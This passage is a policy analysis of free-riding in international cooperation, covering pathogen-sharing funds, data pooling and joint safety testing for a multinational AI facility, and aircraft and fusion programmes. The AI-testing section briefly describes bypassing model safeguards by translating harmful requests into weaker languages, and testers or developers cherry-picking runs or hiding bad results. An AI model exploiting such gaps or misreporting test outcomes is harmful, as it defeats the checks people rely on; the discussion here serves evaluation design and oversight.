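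The company payments look better beside payments to the Cali Fund, which governments launched in 2025 to collect money from businesses that profit from the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes. The data are already in open databases, and the payments are voluntary. The fund was supposed to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

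The influenza payments have averaged about $23 million a year, although *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says that they aren't obligatory either. The difference may be partly that the Cali Fund is new and governments have put off settling its rules until 2028. But influenza companies also need WHO's network every year to update their seasonal vaccines, whereas companies that use the open genetic databases get the same data whether or not they pay.

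### The pandemic agreement

Governments are trying to extend the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the exchange of pathogens for vaccines to an annex. Countries can't start ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*.

Richer countries mostly want a database that scientists can use immediately. They cite January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus and vaccine developers could start work at once. Poorer countries, which had to wait for those vaccines, want guarantees before they share data. Some would limit the database to users who register and sign a contract with WHO, as KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026) explains.

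*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the rival designs that African countries and the EU presented in July 2026. Under the African countries' version, the country that supplied samples and raw data keeps control of them, and users get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's version connects existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work and drive scientists to sources outside the system.

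The negotiators reported "significant progress" on 13 November but had no final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), they plan three more sessions between January and March 2027 and still aim to finish by May.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks both sides are arguing over the wrong source of leverage. A company can often get a pathogen from another country, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence the company used. He would have governments impose the obligation when a company applies to sell its product, a step it can't avoid. This seems right for governments with large markets, but a small country that supplies an important sample would have to rely on them to impose the obligation on its behalf.

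An AI facility could use Love's idea more easily because the partners control the finished model. They could grant every data contributor access in the model's licence, without having to trace which records the model learned from.

### What partners have, and who can pledge it

Most of the data for training frontier models is already public, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their case for pooling the rest. What partners could add is more specialised, and a government often has no right to give it away:

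| Data | Example | Who usually has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Scans linked to later diagnoses | Hospitals or health agencies, under privacy law; sometimes patients |
| Language | Books, newspapers and broadcasts in Estonian | Publishers, authors and broadcasters |
| Scientific | Detector readings, failed experiments | Universities, research teams and their funders |
| Expert-labelled | Scans on which radiologists have marked tumours | Whoever paid for the labels, plus the owner of the scans |

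A health minister who pledges a million patient records may therefore still need permission to share them. EU law gives health data special protection, and removing names isn't enough if a patient can still be identified, for example by a rare disease and a postcode. From 2029, national bodies in the EU are due to start granting permits to use many kinds of health data for research and for training AI. The facility might then apply for records itself, which would make it harder for a government to demand something in return for them. EU law also lets research organisations analyse copyrighted works they can lawfully access, but other users can't do so if the owner has opted out, so a public laboratory might be able to use books that its commercial partner can't.

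Partners also have different incentives to contribute text and labels. Estonia would gain more than anyone else from a model that writes good Estonian, so it has a reason to contribute text even if nobody pays for it. Labels are easier to free-ride on, because once one partner has paid radiologists to mark a set of scans, the others can use the result. The partners could copy the genome funders by paying for labels from a common budget and making delivery a condition of the contract.

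Deciding how much credit each partner should get for its data is harder. A model might find 80% of tumours without scans from partners A and B, 90% with scans from either and 91% with both. If only one partner withdraws, the detection rate falls by just one point, so neither has much leverage alone, although together they add 11 points. One fair method is to credit each partner with its Shapley value, which here is the average of what it adds when it joins first (10 points) and when it joins second (1 point), or 5.5 points. Calculating this requires a separate training run for every combination of partners. Two partners require four runs but ten require 1,024, so a facility would have to estimate the values with small models.

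### Using data without handing over a copy

Some methods let a partner offer the use of its data without handing it over. In federated learning, for example, each hospital would train the current model on its own records and return the changed weights, which the facility would average into a new version for the next round. Each hospital would need chips, engineers and records in a common format, and a small experiment that Belfield cites suggests that training takes about twice as long.

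Even the changes can reveal something about the records, as a much simpler calculation shows. If the average age of 100 patients is 50, and it rises to 50.3 when one more patient joins, the newcomer is about 80. The hospital can hide this by adding random errors. An error of half a year in the second average would throw off the estimate of the newcomer's age by about 50 years, but the average would still be useful. However, an outsider who could ask the same question repeatedly, and got a fresh error each time, could average the errors away. The hospital therefore has to limit the number of answers or add larger errors, and both make the model worse.

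A secure access room is a locked computing environment, usually a remote one. Approved researchers can log in and run programs on the data but can't download the data, and staff check every result before it leaves. Someone has to pay those staff, and the checks take time. If a project needs 20 results, checked one after another, and each check takes three days, researchers wait 60 days. The data owner also needs enough computing power on site, which most hospitals don't have for large training runs.

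These rooms work well for statistics and for testing a finished model. They are less suited to training a model that will leave the room, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Staff can read a table of averages but can't inspect billions of weights for a patient's history. The partners could keep the weights in the room as well and let outsiders only send questions, with some risk that someone could extract a record by asking the right question.

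The simplest precaution is to run AI tools locally and keep data in the country. Luxembourg's government said its partnership with the French AI company Mistral would do both, according to The Decoder's *Luxembourg partners with Mistral AI to bring artificial intelligence to government*.

A partner that keeps its data at home retains more leverage than one that delivers a copy, because it can refuse to take part in the next training run. It still loses some leverage after the first run, since the other partners keep the model trained on its data. Keeping data at home is therefore most useful to partners whose data keep changing. If a model needs to be trained on an archive only once, the partner that owns it would do better to ask for its GPU-hours before training starts.

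### CERN and Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN and Mistral signed a statement of intent to build an AI model for particle physics. CERN says the two will train it on billions of simulated collisions, so that one model can identify particles, flag unexpected signals and do other tasks that are otherwise split between specialised programs. CERN brings physics expertise, data and large-scale computing, and Mistral brings experience in training large models.

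CERN has practical reasons to share. It expects an upgrade due around 2030 to increase the number of collisions tenfold, and its AI strategy describes limits on money, energy and specialist staff. If the model works, CERN's physicists will benefit every day. Mistral gets a demanding scientific problem and, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. That may overstate Mistral's access. CERN stores about an exabyte of real measurements, but its announcement mentions only simulated collisions as training data.

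Simulations are convenient to share because they contain no personal information and CERN can produce more. But producing them takes a lot of computing, much of which normally comes from the grid that agencies in 42 countries supply. If the training data were produced on that grid, those agencies would have paid for part of CERN's contribution and could reasonably expect to use the model.

CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, wants capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". But Alliancy's *Le CERN et Mistral AI s’allient pour entraîner une IA* notes that CERN's statement of intent with Mistral AI doesn't specify how the partners will share the model and its weights, or divide the costs and computing. CERN should settle the rights to the weights before it delivers the simulations. It will have some leverage later, because the upgraded collider will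 need new simulations and probably a new version of the model, but that is several years away.

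## What would persuade partners to contribute safety testing?

A safety tester has less to bargain with than a hospital that contributes scans. The hospital can hold back its scans until the other partners have paid for them, but a warning about a dangerous model does the most good when everybody hears it. The tester pays for staff, computing and secure access to the model, and every government that trusts the result can then use it for free.

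### Methods, languages and safeguards

Safety testing has the same problem as the shared research in the five-partner example, where a partner pays 100 for a unit and gets back only 30. Partners would need different incentives to contribute anyway, depending on which part of the testing they provide.

A test method consists of tasks, software to run them and rules for scoring the answers. One good method can serve everyone (Hirshleifer's best-shot case), so each partner would rather wait for another to develop it. Singapore's institute publishes its testing software, Moonshot, as open source, so latecomers can use it without having paid for its development. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports a similar argument that private companies may produce too few benchmarks and auditing tools because they seek profit.

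Each partner can test models in its own languages, which the others can't easily do. Kenya learns little about how a model behaves in Kiswahili from a Korean test, so it has its own reason to pay for a Kiswahili one. Partners also have their own reasons to test particular uses of AI. A country whose banks plan to let AI agents move money will want fraud tests whether or not its partners do.

People can bypass a model's safeguards at their weakest point. If a model refuses to write a scam in English but will do it in Telugu, a criminal anywhere can translate the request into Telugu. Korea therefore has some interest in paying for tests in languages that no partner speaks. Giving testers copies of an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. Letting them use the model remotely would avoid this, but some tests require access to its internal workings.

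The computing for safety tests can be cheap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours to study speech recognition in two African languages. At €2.30 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than €50. Tests of hacking agents need far more computing, but a facility with thousands of processors would probably find computing time more easily than good testers.

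### Three joint tests

Governments have tested models together through a network of AI safety and security institutes launched in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first guide for outside evaluators.

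The network is still active, but Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. The table lists the three they found.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Four, all unnamed |
| Main tasks | School maths, reading, general questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
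| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Others that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a first exercise in which three institutes gave the same maths problems to the same model and got scores more than five points apart. They compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs read the model's answers and limited the length of those answers. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. On the reading test, the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer on its instructions, and it got a score almost ten points above the British one.

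For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some harmless and others asking for help with crimes or trying to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards in other languages lagged slightly behind those in English, generally by no more than 10–15%. The institutes also tried scoring the answers with another AI model, which disagreed with the human scorers most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers.

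The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents on 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each language. On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These low pass rates somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it couldn't use a tool. Two other models judged the agents and disagreed with humans on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The model judges were usually too lenient.

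The hacking tests showed that institutes can save money by running half as many attempts. Each model got ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so testing one model could use about 3 billion tokens. But the results became hardly more precise after five attempts, and doubling the token limit barely helped. Other institutes can use this finding without having paid for the tests.

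A government choosing a model for its hospitals would learn much less, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which got which score, and Seah and colleagues don't name either agent. The institutes say they were mainly studying how to test, which is reasonable for early exercises, but partners in a facility would expect to find out which model is safe to use.

### Who did the work

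In all three exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Singapore and the UK each led part of every exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

Kenya's role grew. In the second testing exercise, its staff scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the accompanying tools. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which isn't a member.

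Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. It may have preferred to do the language work, and the published reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Dividing the work is also efficient, since ten institutes don't all need to run the same test. But a partner that has never run a model can't easily check the others' results or continue the work if they stop.

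An early forecast of who would free-ride was only partly right. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) expected Japan's institute to rely on tests by others, and thought the EU and Canada unlikely to be at the frontier of testing. The forecast fits Canada best, since Japan helped lead the second testing exercise a few months later and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests in the third.

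Budgets may explain some of the differences. Britain started its institute with £100 million, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. These founding budgets are a poor guide to what the institutes spend now. Staff numbers are even harder to compare. Authorship is one rough measure, and the paper on the third exercise by Adan and colleagues lists 14 authors from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from the UK, nine from Canada, four from Kenya and three from Japan. Australia has the most authors although it led nothing, so author counts are weak evidence of how much work each institute did.

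### What testers get in return

Early access to new models is probably the most valuable thing a tester can get, because it lets a government prepare its defences before criminals have the same tool. The UK's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and the British technology secretary said many countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

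However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel a developer to share a model. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

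Britain had already paid for testers when this happened, so it was in much the same position as a partner that has paid for machines in another country. A multinational facility could offer testers more secure access because the partners would own the model. They could put a right of access in the founding agreement instead of relying on a company's goodwill.

Countries that write the testing methods gain influence over standards. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, notes that the network's preliminary consensus on testing reflects many of its own institute's efforts, and that the institute will continue to advocate for US interests. The network's 2026 guide also builds on a NIST document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a country's draft becomes the common standard, its companies won't have to change much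 to meet it. This gives governments a selfish reason to write testing methods, the part of testing they would otherwise most like to leave to others.

Testers might also want a say in whether the facility releases a model. The partners could allow any member that has completed an agreed test to delay a release by 30 days, and require a majority vote for anything longer. If a model loses half its value in a year, it would lose about 5.5% of its value during a 30-day delay. That loss seems acceptable if the warning is serious. A full veto would be riskier, because a tester could use it to demand more GPU-hours.

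In 2026 governments mostly offered one another cooperation without specifying how much. Britain and Australia agreed in May to share research findings and insights into new models' capabilities, and perhaps to exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The renewed British-Canadian partnership of October goes a little further (reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, 2026). The two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of each other's security practices and will explore coordinated tests. Neither announcement specifies a test, a number of staff or a deadline, so nobody could show that a government had failed to deliver.

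### How chemical regulators accept each other's tests

Chemical regulators solved a similar problem. Without an agreement, a company selling a pesticide in five countries might have to test it five times. Since 1981, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has required its members to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, according to the OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Non-members can also join the agreement.

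The OECD's guidelines set out how to do each test, and its principles cover how the laboratory works, including how it prevents contamination, calibrates its equipment and keeps its records. Each country has a programme for inspecting its own laboratories, and a 1989 decision set the terms on which governments recognise each other's inspections. Each national programme also gets an on-site evaluation every ten years. A German regulator can trust a Japanese laboratory without visiting it because Japanese inspectors have checked the laboratory and other countries have evaluated Japan's inspection programme.

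Governments have to accept the test data but can draw their own conclusions from it. Germany could allow a chemical that Japan bans, even though both rely on the same test. Partners in an AI facility would probably need the same freedom, because a defence ministry and a school system can reasonably disagree about whether a model that fails 2% of its tests is safe enough.

The savings seem large. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts them at more than €309 million a year, up from a net €177 million in an earlier estimate based on 2006–08 data. These figures cover all of the OECD's work on chemicals, not only the acceptance of tests, and the OECD was estimating the value of its own programme.

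Much of the saving goes to the chemical industry, which pays for tests of the products it wants to sell, so governments have less of the cost to shift onto one another. The partners in an AI facility could do something similar by paying for safety tests out of the training budget. Setting aside 1% of the budget for a $6 billion training run would provide $60 million for testing, and no institute would have to work for the others at its own expense.

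The rest of the chemical system would be harder to copy. Developers can change a model every few weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same after it is tested, so a ten-year inspection cycle would be far too slow. Methods for testing models are also less settled. Three well-staffed institutes got different results on school maths until they compared logs, so partners would need common record-keeping rules before they could accept each other's results on something as difficult as hacking.

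### Distrust and missing results

Partners may want to repeat a test because they suspect the tester of favouring its own companies. Repeating every test would waste most of the saving from sharing them, but repeating a random sample can be enough. If a host reports 50 results and has faked five, partners who rerun ten at random have a 69% chance of catching at least one fake. They should use the original code and settings, since the first joint exercise showed that honest testers' scores can differ by five points. Some repetition is useful even when partners trust each other, because it can reveal honest mistakes, as when Singapore found that its first score was too low.

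A developer or host that withholds bad results is harder to catch, since partners can't rerun a test they don't know about. It could also run a test many times and publish only the best run. A model that behaves safely in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of producing at least one safe run in ten attempts. The remedy is to register the test, the number of runs and the passing score in advance. After the first exercise, the institutes discussed registering experiments beforehand and agreeing on how to report negative results.

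Testers also have a reason to keep quiet about bad results if a developer controls their access. The commercial programmes that gave free access or computing to the African projects in Adan and colleagues' study don't publish their rules on what researchers may report. A facility's founding agreement could let testers publish without the host's approval and bar the host from cutting off their access because of a bad result.

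Transparency about test results needs an exception for dangerous details. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold information such as weapons-related test questions. A host could abuse that exception to hide an embarrassing result. To prevent this, the tester could publish the score and the date and give the full record in confidence to two or three other partners.

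### A pledge that others can check

A government that pledges "support for safety testing" could keep its promise by sending one official to a conference. A useful pledge would be more like this:

| What the partner promises | Example | How the others can check |
|---|---|---|
| A named test | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in Kiswahili, on every new model | Compare the results with the registered list of tasks |
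| Staff | Two testers for six months, or 12 staff-months | Names and time records |
| Repeats | Ten randomly chosen tests by other partners each year | Logs and code |
| Publication | A summary within 30 days, and a full report within 90 | Dates on a public register |

Partners need each pledge to specify both staff-months and a named test. A government could assign people who do little if it pledged only staff-months, or rush the job if it pledged only a test. Partners can use a rough calculation to check whether the two match. Testing two models on 156 tasks produces 312 records. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes 78 hours, and a second reader to catch mistakes brings the total to 156 hours, or about one staff-month. Translating the tasks and analysing the results might take several more staff-months, so a partner that claimed 12 for this test would need to justify the figure.

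The pledge should also name the decision the test is meant to inform, as France's institute recommends for evaluators with limited resources. Otherwise a partner could fulfil the pledge with a test that is easy to run but useless to everyone else. A pledge to test a model before the partners publish its weights would work well, because the result could still change what they do.

The facility would also have obligations to the partners that test its model. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one area of testing, receive computing and model access directly, know several years ahead how long that access will last, and be free to publish separately. These conditions would cost the partners little compared with training the model, and would give a small country a reason to keep contributing, since its staff would gain skills it could use outside the facility.

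If a partner misses its testing deadline, the others could give its lead role to another institute and suspend its right to delay releases. Cutting off its access to models would make less sense, because it then couldn't finish the test. The deadline should run from the day the tester receives the model. Otherwise, a host that feared a bad result could make the tester miss the deadline by delaying access.

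## How have partners free-ridden in joint weapons and fusion programmes?

Clear cases of free-riding are hard to find in joint aircraft and fusion programmes. Workshare, the part of a programme's contracts that goes to a partner's own firms, has helped to keep partners paying. It rewards them for taking part, just as a safety institute has more reason to keep testing if its staff gain skills from the work. The rules for dividing contracts, late payments and disputes over who controls the design have done more damage than free-riding.

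### Why states pay for workshare

Suppose four countries spend €10 billion on a joint aircraft and one of them pays 30%. Under a strict workshare rule, its firms get €3 billion of the contracts. The country still pays for its aircraft, because its engineers have to do €3 billion of work and could have done something else. But the government gets some of the money back in taxes, the engineers learn to build a modern aircraft, and ministers can point to the jobs. In the earlier five-partner example, a partner paid for a unit costing 100 only if it got more than 70 in private benefits, and workshare can supply much of that.

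The same wish for work can lead a country to promise to buy more aircraft than it needs, because a bigger order brings its firms a bigger share of the work. Each partner may also insist on its own assembly line when one would be enough for all of them. Companies that cooperate on one aircraft usually compete to sell others, so they don't want to teach each other how to design aircraft.

Free-riding is different from under-delivery, renegotiation and hold-up. A country that pays half its share and still gets all the research data is free-riding. One that orders and receives half the aircraft it planned has under-delivered rather than free-ridden, even though its partners may then pay more for each of theirs. A country that asks for new terms because its needs have changed is renegotiating. Hold-up is when a country waits until its partners have spent money they can't recover and then demands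 a better deal.

### What collaboration adds to the bill

*Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, compares the total development costs of five joint projects with those of the national projects that officials had considered instead. The last column shows what each partner would pay if the partners split a joint project's total equally.

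| Project | Partners | Joint development cost (national alternative = 100) | Cost per partner, split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 49 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 60 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 54 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 72 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 71 |

In five joint projects, collaboration added between 41% and 96% to the total cost. Defenders of joint projects reply that each partner still pays less than it would alone, and an equal partner in these five would have saved between 28% and 51%. But a country saves this much only if it would otherwise have developed its own equipment. A country that would otherwise have bought an American aircraft might have saved nothing.

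The numbers are less reliable than they look because they are estimates made when governments approved the projects, and nobody built the national alternatives. They also closely match an old rule of thumb that total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. If a one-country project costs 100, the rule predicts 141 for two partners, 173 for three and 200 for four. Officials may have used the rule to make some of the estimates, in which case the table is poor evidence for it. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no simple linear relationship between the number of partners and inefficiency.

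The table covers only development. Partners can save on production by building more units of the same design, but Economics Observatory notes that they also tend to duplicate test centres and assembly lines.

Sharing research seems to be much better value than sharing factories. The British defence ministry spent about £40 million a year on joint research programmes and valued the technology it got from them at around £200 million. It also swapped existing research with other countries, which cost almost nothing and brought in knowledge it valued at £280 million a year. These valuations may be too high because the ministry's own experts made them.

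A partner sometimes pays more than its share. For TRACER, Britain wanted 316 vehicles and the United States between 1,000 and 1,500. Britain would have bought at most a quarter of them, but it paid half the cost of defining the project in order to keep an equal say.

### Eurofighter and the price of a bigger order

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to divide production of the Eurofighter according to how many each planned to buy. Britain and Germany originally planned to buy 250 each, which entitled each to a third of the work. After reunification, Germany decided it needed only 140 but still claimed a third, according to The Independent's *pounds 10bn Eurofighter deal agreed at last*. If the other three had ordered the numbers they later settled on, Germany's 140 would have entitled it to 24% of the work.

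The British and German governments bargained over the gap. Flight International reported that a British minister said he could accept a German share of 27–28%, given what Germany had already spent on development. Germany then raised its order to 180 aircraft, 40 more than it had said it needed, at least partly to keep its factories busy. Jeziorski had reported before the decision that the purpose would be to keep about 30% of the production work.

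The first two columns of figures in the table show the plan in 1998, when Hansard (1998) recorded the official work shares. All four countries later cut their orders.

| | Planned aircraft | Share of work | Ordered by 2011 | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37.4% | 160 | 33.9% |
| Germany | 180 | 29.0% | 143 | 30.3% |
| Italy | 121 | 19.5% | 96 | 20.3% |
| Spain | 87 | 14.0% | 73 | 15.5% |
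| Total | 620 | 100% | 472 | 100% |

Germany stopped at 143, as AIN (2011) reported, three more than it had wanted before the argument over shares. It had gained a larger entitlement with an order it didn't complete at the time. Yet Germany ended up with slightly more than its planned share of the orders, because Britain cut its own by 31% and Germany by only 21%. (Germany, Italy and Spain have all ordered more since 2020.)

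Britain therefore looks more like the free-rider, with 37.4% of the Eurofighter work and 33.9% of the orders. But it didn't break the agreement. The partners had capped each country's liability at a sum of money, according to the British official in charge, quoted in FlightGlobal. Eurofighters had become more expensive, so Britain reached its cap with fewer aircraft. The partners had also agreed on ways to correct any mismatch between work and entitlement over the life of the programme, which may have narrowed the gap.

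A cut in one partner's order can still hurt the others if they share fixed costs by the number of aircraft. Suppose the factories' tooling costs £6.2 billion, or £10 million for each of 620 aircraft. If Britain orders 72 fewer and the partners recalculate, the cost rises to £11.3 million per aircraft, and the other three partners pay about £510 million more in total. They can prevent this by fixing their shares of such costs at the start. Britain's development bill worked this way and didn't fall when Britain bought fewer aircraft.

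Britain also paid heavily for its cut through a higher cost per aircraft. The National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), an audit of the British part of the programme, puts development and production at £20.2 billion, or £126 million per aircraft, 75% more than the £72 million implied by the approved plan. Some of the increase paid for making the aircraft more capable.

The auditors attribute £2.2 billion of a £3.5 billion cost increase largely to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and complex technology, which rigid workshare rules made harder to handle. They couldn't separate these causes. The four countries spread the design and production of components widely among themselves, and each had its own final assembly line. Matthews and Al-Saadi's *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* also describes political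 constraints on the supply chain. In an earlier survey, British programme managers blamed cooperation for only £145 million of a net £1.3 billion overrun on all joint development projects. They may have budgeted for most of the inefficiency in advance, which would have kept it out of the overrun.

Decisions were also slow, because the key ones needed the consent of all four countries. Britain upgraded its oldest Eurofighters for ground attack on its own, and they were ready for combat four years after it first approached industry. The joint upgrade for newer aircraft was due to take seven years, although it was also a bigger job. British pilots flew 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while each other partner's pilots flew fewer than 4,000, so Britain needed the upgrades more urgently. Workshare and the need for consensus probably cost the partners much more than free-riding did.

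### The F-35 and Turkey's removal

The US-led F-35 programme tried to avoid guaranteeing partners a share of the work. Partner countries paid to join the development phase, and their firms could then compete for contracts on price and quality. Britain paid about $2 billion for the top level of membership. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for the second level, while Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid less than $200 million for the third. Together these payments covered only about a tenth of development costs. The United States, which wanted by far the most aircraft, paid nearly all the rest, roughly as alliance theory would predict.

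Joining the F-35 programme early brought Britain industrial benefits, according to *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme*. Britain has since spent £11 billion on the programme, so its entry fee was a small part of what it has paid.

Canadian firms won well over $1 billion of F-35 contracts before Canada ordered any of the aircraft. Canada had paid membership dues to the programme since 1997, but it didn't place an order until January 2023, after a 2015 election promise not to buy the F-35. It wasn't quite free-riding, because it kept paying the dues that made its firms eligible for contracts. But a country that never placed an order would have taken work that other buyers were paying for.

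The most serious dispute in the F-35 programme was over a partner's purchase of Russian weapons, not its contributions. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme after it took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the aircraft and said it had already paid about $1.4 billion, but it couldn't take home the few that the manufacturer had finished.

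Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme was close to the reverse of free-riding, because Turkey had paid and lost access. Turkish officials could reasonably see the removal as hold-up, and American officials could reasonably see it as the consequence of a security risk that Turkey had chosen to take. Workshare made the removal expensive for both countries. Turkish firms made more than 900 parts, and an American official estimated that moving production elsewhere would cost $500–600 million. The programme kept buying Turkish parts for some time after the removal because it couldn't replace all the suppliers at once.

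### ITER and unpaid cash

ITER, the fusion reactor whose site the EU and Japan bargained over, has seven members. The EU pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one-eleventh (9.1%) each. Before India joined, each non-host partner had expected to pay 10%. The American share will rise to 13% once the reactor is operating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

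ITER's members contribute mostly components, which Physics Today puts at more than 80% of the project's total cost. Each member contracts with its own firms and pays for any overruns, so several members make the same type of part. For example, Europe agreed to supply five of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel, and South Korea the other four. A single supplier might have been cheaper, but Europe and South Korea would not both have gained experience of building the sections.

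A 2005 US law sets out what the United States must get in return for contributing to ITER. US firms must make a share of the high-technology components at least as large as the US share of the cost, and the United States must be protected from cost overruns on parts made by other members and have access to all the data.

A partner's bill can rise even when its percentage share is fixed. The estimated cost of the American contribution rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion by 2014, according to the American Institute of Physics. The current estimate is $6.5 billion in 2023 prices. A legislator who voted for the project in 2005 could fairly say they had agreed to a much smaller bill.

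The United States has been the least reliable payer among ITER's members. It left at the end of the 1990s, after helping to design an earlier and larger reactor. Europe, Japan and Russia then designed one expected to cost about half as much, and the United States rejoined in 2003. It had avoided several years of design costs and returned with full rights, so it was free-riding a little. The others didn't insist on an entry fee, presumably because they wanted the Americans to help pay for construction.

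US funding for ITER was irregular. The US government planned to spend $160 million on the project in budget year 2008, but Congress cut most of it in December 2007, nearly three months after the budget year began. In budget years 2016 and 2017, the United States made no cash payments for work at the French site, and by the end owed $65 million (Physics Today). Its supply of components in 2017 also fell about $50 million short. An ITER spokesman said that the other five non-host members were contributing their share.

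Cash is the easiest part of the American contribution to ITER for Congress to cut, because it goes to France. Spending on components goes to American companies and laboratories, and by the end of 2023 ITER had paid for work in 46 states. That work gave dozens of members of Congress a reason to protect the programme, but a much weaker reason to pay for the staff in France who had to assemble the parts.

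Of the five programmes, the US shortfall at ITER comes closest to true free-riding, since the United States kept its right to all of ITER's data. But the $115 million missing in 2016 and 2017 was small, about 2% of the extra $5.2 billion that ITER announced in 2024, when it also delayed full operation from 2035 to 2039. The Congressional Research Service lists technical complexity, the split of components among members, poor management, cost overruns and the Covid-19 pandemic as causes of the delays. Changing the material of the reactor's inner wall will alone cost about $1 billion.

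Late components can do more harm than missing cash, because the whole assembly may have to wait for one of them. The ITER Organization, which runs the site, received €541 million in cash in 2023. If a non-host member's late part kept the site open for an extra year at that cost, that member would pay only €49 million and the others €492 million. The true loss would be lower, because some staff would have useful work while they waited, but the late member would still bear only a small part of it.

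By May 2024 the United States had delivered 60% of the components it had promised. That doesn't necessarily mean it is behind schedule, since the plan gives it until December 2035 to finish the rest.

The United States has also used the possibility of leaving ITER to press for changes. The US Department of Energy's *US Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) recommended staying until 2018 and then reconsidering, with support conditional on continued progress and management reforms. This renegotiation was probably useful, because ITER's management did need to improve and the other members would benefit too.

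### How FCAS collapsed

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The plan was to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040 with a new fighter, drones and a shared data network, at a cost of roughly €100 billion. The French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus was Germany's main contractor.

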